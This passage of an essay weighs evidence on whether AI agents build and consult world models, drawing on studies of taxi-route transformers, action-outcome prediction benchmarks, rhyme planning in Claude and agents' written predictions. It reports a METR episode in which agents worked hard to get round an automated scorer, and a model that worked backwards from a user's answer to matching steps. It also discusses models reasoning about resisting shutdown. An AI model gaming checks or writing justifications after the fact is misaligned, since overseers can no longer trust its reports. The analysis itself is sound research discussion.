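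The agents of 2026 satisfy the tracking reading, and GPT-3 surely did too, because a network that has learned from a large part of the internet can hardly avoid carrying some information about what the text describes. This conclusion might hold even if nearly all the probing research failed, since anything that reacts to its surroundings satisfies the reading.

### A taxi that loses its place

On the action-outcome reading, a street map is a transition function, because it gives the intersection that follows from each turn. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether networks learn such a function from taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride was a line of text containing the origin, the destination and the turns, and the networks learned to predict the next turn. The best network, trained on random walks through the streets,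 chose a legal turn 99% of the time.

However, when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by the network's choices, the map looked little like Manhattan. When they forced detours by overriding three in four of its choices, its directions got much worse. They concluded that its world model was incoherent. For two years this was a leading example of a system that did a job almost perfectly without a proper model of the world.

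In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) then looked inside the same network and found a good map. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they changed the encoded position to another intersection near the destination, the network usually chose the correct turn from there. They could also predict the next intersection from the network's state and a turn, with 89.2% accuracy on legal turns at intersections excluded from the probe's training.

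The network made errors because it sometimes lost track of its position on the map. It represents about 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activations, so their representations overlap. On long, unfamiliar rides, the signal for the true position weakens, and the network may then favour a turn that is legal at some other intersection. Most mix-ups are harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position throughout each ride, the success rate on detour rides rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

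One of the original tests checked whether the network allowed the same continuations after two routes that end at the same intersection. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, and in 94 of them the network allowed different continuations. Yet in every pair, the network's activations represented the taxi at the correct intersection after both routes.

The favorable findings apply only to the network trained on random walks. Two others, trained on shortest routes or on shortest routes with some random variation, did much worse.

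| Training rides | Intersections read with at least 90% accuracy | Next intersection predicted correctly | Detour rides that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Shortest routes with variation | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

The network in the first row was also smaller, but the other two were the same size. A network trained only on efficient journeys apparently needs little of the map. This is a reason for caution about agents trained mainly on records of sensible behaviour, which may have learned much less about the results of unusual actions.

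The network may not consult even the good map when it chooses a turn. Beckmann and colleagues found that it favours turns that are legal at its current position and turns that point towards the destination. When they removed the preference for turns towards the destination, the network still made legal turns but seldom reached distant destinations. Neither preference requires the network to work out where a turn leads before making it. The network seems to use its knowledge of which intersection comes next mainly after the turn, to update its position. If so, it satisfies the action-outcome reading but fails the query reading.

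Vafa and other colleagues ran a different test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network that predicted the orbits of planets well, but when they adapted it to new physics problems, it did not apply Newton's mechanics. A network can predict where a planet will be next week by continuing a familiar curve, but it needs something like a representation of force to predict what would happen if a passing star pulled the planet sideways. Beckmann and colleagues' result shows that a network can have a good internal model even when its behaviour fails, but nobody seems to have found Newton's mechanics inside the orbit network.

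### Predicting what a command will return

The networks above are small, and each covers one subject. A large language model is trained on text about file systems, web shops and chemistry, and researchers can prompt it to predict what an action would do. The most extensive measurements come from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) tests models on 2,170 real moments from the work of AI agents. A model is given what has happened so far and the agent's next action, such as running a script or tapping "Buy Now", and has to write what the computer will return. Another model compares this prediction with the real result and scores it for accuracy, consistency and other qualities, on a scale up to 100.

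A Qwen model trained specifically for prediction had the highest average score, 58.71, narrowly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 58.25 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 57.80. The Qwen model's developers also designed the test. GPT-5.4 scored 70.10 on software tool calls and 66.29 on programming, but only 37.26 on web searches. Predicting a search result requires knowing what is on the web that day, which has little to do with understanding how searches work.

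A score of 58 doesn't mean that a model predicts correctly 58% of the time. The test also has no human participants. A programmer would probably do badly at writing out a terminal's response word for word but might still know whether the command would work, which is what matters for choosing a command. Models released since June 2026 may do better.

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) comes closer to testing the knowledge a planner needs, because it measures how well models predict the benefit of an untried change to an AI experiment. Giving the models records of earlier experiments in the same setting improved their ranking of untried changes in all five settings. The correlation between predicted and real rankings rose by 0.27 on average, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 a useless one. The models also did better than two standard statistical methods that used the same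 records. So a language model's mapping from actions to outcomes can improve after training, when the model reads about new results.

On this evidence, current agents satisfy the action-outcome reading for many ordinary actions on computers, though they make errors that would matter in practice. GPT-3 probably satisfied it less consistently. This conclusion would be weaker if the predictions depended on having seen nearly the same command before. A good test would give models invented software with unfamiliar rules, let them read the manual, and ask them to predict what each command does. If their predictions were mostly wrong, their mapping from actions to outcomes would look more like the vending machine's list.

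### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Asking a language model what a command would do shows that the mapping from commands to their effects is available, but it is the person asking who queries it. Evidence that the model queries the mapping itself has to come from what happens as it chooses its own words. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for this evidence in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

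In one test, Lindsey and colleagues had a language model complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Although the model writes one word at a time, Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that it was already representing words that rhyme with "grab it" before it wrote the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that led to "green" and no longer rhymed.

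This meets much of what the query reading requires. The state at the line break is about a word the model hasn't written yet, an alternative was available, and changing the state changed the whole line. Carlsmith counts producing a sentence as an action and allows a planner to work backwards from a desired end, which is roughly what the model did here.

The evidence is weakest on prediction. The model has to represent that ending the line with "rabbit" would make a rhyme, but the experiments don't show that it compared what would follow from "rabbit" with what would follow from "habit". Reading "grab it" may just activate rhyming words, and the most strongly activated one then becomes the target. In a LessWrong discussion of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a commenter who appears to be one of the researchers gives a smaller example, which they call planning on a very, very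 small scale. Asked what to call someone who studies the stars, Claude has to choose "astronomer" before it can write "An" rather than "A".

In both examples, the world is the model's own text. A rhyme can work without any response from outside, whereas an agent that deletes a file has to account for what the computer and its users will do. Lindsey and colleagues' methods also capture only part of the computation in a model, a limit that *Language model mysteries revealed*, a summary on a forum run by DeepLearning.AI, mentions too. The methods could show that this kind of planning occurs in certain examples, but not how often it occurs or whether larger agents use it to choose commands.

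### When the agent writes down the consequences

An agent that writes out its reasoning may not need to predict the results of its actions entirely inside the network. Suppose an agent has to free space on a full disk. It writes that deleting the log files would destroy records the accountants need, while deleting temporary files would only make the next start slower. Then it deletes the temporary files. The text contains predictions about both actions, including the one the agent rejects. The network reads this text again as it writes the command, much as a person could work out their chances on paper.

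The query reading doesn't require the model of the world to be inside the network. If the agent's command depends on the predictions it wrote, the network and its text together satisfy the reading. If the network would have deleted the temporary files whatever predictions it wrote, those predictions don't help satisfy the reading.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the connection between the steps a model writes and the computation it performs varies. For an easy sum, Claude 3.5 Haiku carried out the steps it wrote. For a hard one, they found no sign that it had calculated the result it wrote. In another case, a user suggested an answer, and the model worked backwards from it to steps that would lead there. An agent could similarly settle on an action and then write predictions that make that action look best.

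Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested whether better predictions lead to better choices. They trained copies of a language model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, in a text game about household tasks. One copy was rewarded for predicting what the game would return after each action, and a second for matching the result of a different action. A third was rewarded at random, as if by coin toss. All three then had to complete tasks by choosing from a list of possible actions.

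| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks solved in one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.75% | 11.48% | 56.20% |
| True results | 57.00% | 37.30% | 83.94% |
| Mismatched results | 27.25% | 34.55% | 83.21% |
| Random rewards | 52.75% | 30.41% | 87.23% |

The copy that learned from mismatched results made less than half as many correct predictions as the copy that learned from true ones, but it solved nearly as many tasks. Without the list of actions, it did better in a single attempt (14.52% against 8.95%). All three kinds of training seem to have helped mostly in ways unrelated to learning how the world works. For example, the trained copies spent much less time stuck in loops.

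Che and colleagues describe a decision by the copy with mismatched training. While holding an apple it had to heat, the copy wrote that heating the apple in the microwave wouldn't work because there was no apple inside. It then told the game to heat the apple with the microwave, which worked. If its choice had depended on its written prediction, it would have done something else.

These results may instead mean that rewarding the model for wrong answers taught it to report bad predictions without changing the knowledge it acts on. The game also has simple rules, and an agent can do well in it without predicting the exact wording of the next message. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) argues that accurate prediction and good decisions serve different goals. It reports better results from training agents on what they say they understand or are unsure about than from training them to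 predict the next message.

To be a queried model in this sense, the text also has to compare options, and often it doesn't. Che and colleagues had another model label a sample of reasoning steps. By its labels, the reasoning considered more than one action in 7.7% of steps before training and 12.3% after training on true results. In the other steps, any comparison would have to happen inside the network. Larger models may make such comparisons more often. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that training a larger model to predict results improved its scores on seven tests of agents, which the Qwen team attributes to the model learning to simulate an action's result before taking it. The higher scores alone can't confirm this explanation, since Che and colleagues also got gains from random rewards.

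*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes an episode from July 2026 in which agents in a security test had a way to produce the required answer but expected an automated scorer to reject it because of how they had obtained it. No such check seems to have existed, yet the agents put great effort into getting round it. This is hard to explain unless their choices depended on a prediction about an action they were holding back from.

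Language-model agents probably satisfy the query reading on some occasions, but the proportion is unknown. GPT-3 is still an open case, as Carlsmith said, because it wrote no separate reasoning by default and nobody has done comparable experiments on its internal states. The most direct way to reduce this uncertainty would be to edit an agent's written predictions and leave everything else alone. In the disk example, a researcher could swap the predicted consequences, so that the text described the temporary files as the ones the accountants needed. If agents usually switched to deleting the logs, the written predictions would be guiding them. If they usually deleted the temporary files anyway, that would be evidence against the text being a queried model, though the network might still be using internal predictions.

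### The off switch and more computing power

Carlsmith's test for strategic awareness asks whether a system could say, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. He noted in 2021 that training on huge amounts of internet text seemed a poor way to limit what a system understands about its situation. Current language models can discuss both subjects at length, and their knowledge of computing power seems to be practical as well as general. In an example from *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the model predicts that a script will crash because the computer runs out of memory, so it could probably also say what more memory would do.

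The question about the off switch is harder because the answer depends on people as well as machines. An agent would have to predict who would notice, how quickly they would react and what else they could switch off. The prediction measurements described above cover tool calls, screens and search results, and provide almost no evidence of how well an agent could make predictions of this kind about people.

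Carlsmith also phrased his questions in the first person, which may matter. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared language models' predictions about their own behaviour with what they did. On four sets of questions, frontier models' self-reports were not detectably more accurate than those of smaller models. The frontier models' predictions also fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as they fitted the frontier models' own. The predictions seemed to reflect how AI assistants behave in general, with little information about each model's own tendencies. So a model's answer about what would happen if it resisted a shutdown may describe a typical AI system, perhaps one from the fiction and commentary in its training text.

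The system's models of the world must guide its plans as well as produce good answers. Language-model agents are more likely to meet this requirement than the delivery robot whose route planner had no access to its language component, because a single network both answers questions and writes commands. But the network may not use the knowledge behind its answers when it writes commands. Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lepori and others, which found that language models can build a representation from the text they are given and still sometimes fail to use it when they need it.

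Current agents therefore probably have models broad enough to answer Carlsmith's questions roughly, though confirming this would take a careful comparison with people. It is less certain that they plan with those models, and this may vary by task. A convincing test would give agents many versions of the same job that differ only in one fact about the off switch or the available computers, such as whether the switch works. Agents that plan with their models should change their plans when the fact affects the job and keep them the same when it doesn't. Researchers could then look for where the network represents that fact and alter that representation, as Li and colleagues did with a disc on the Othello board.
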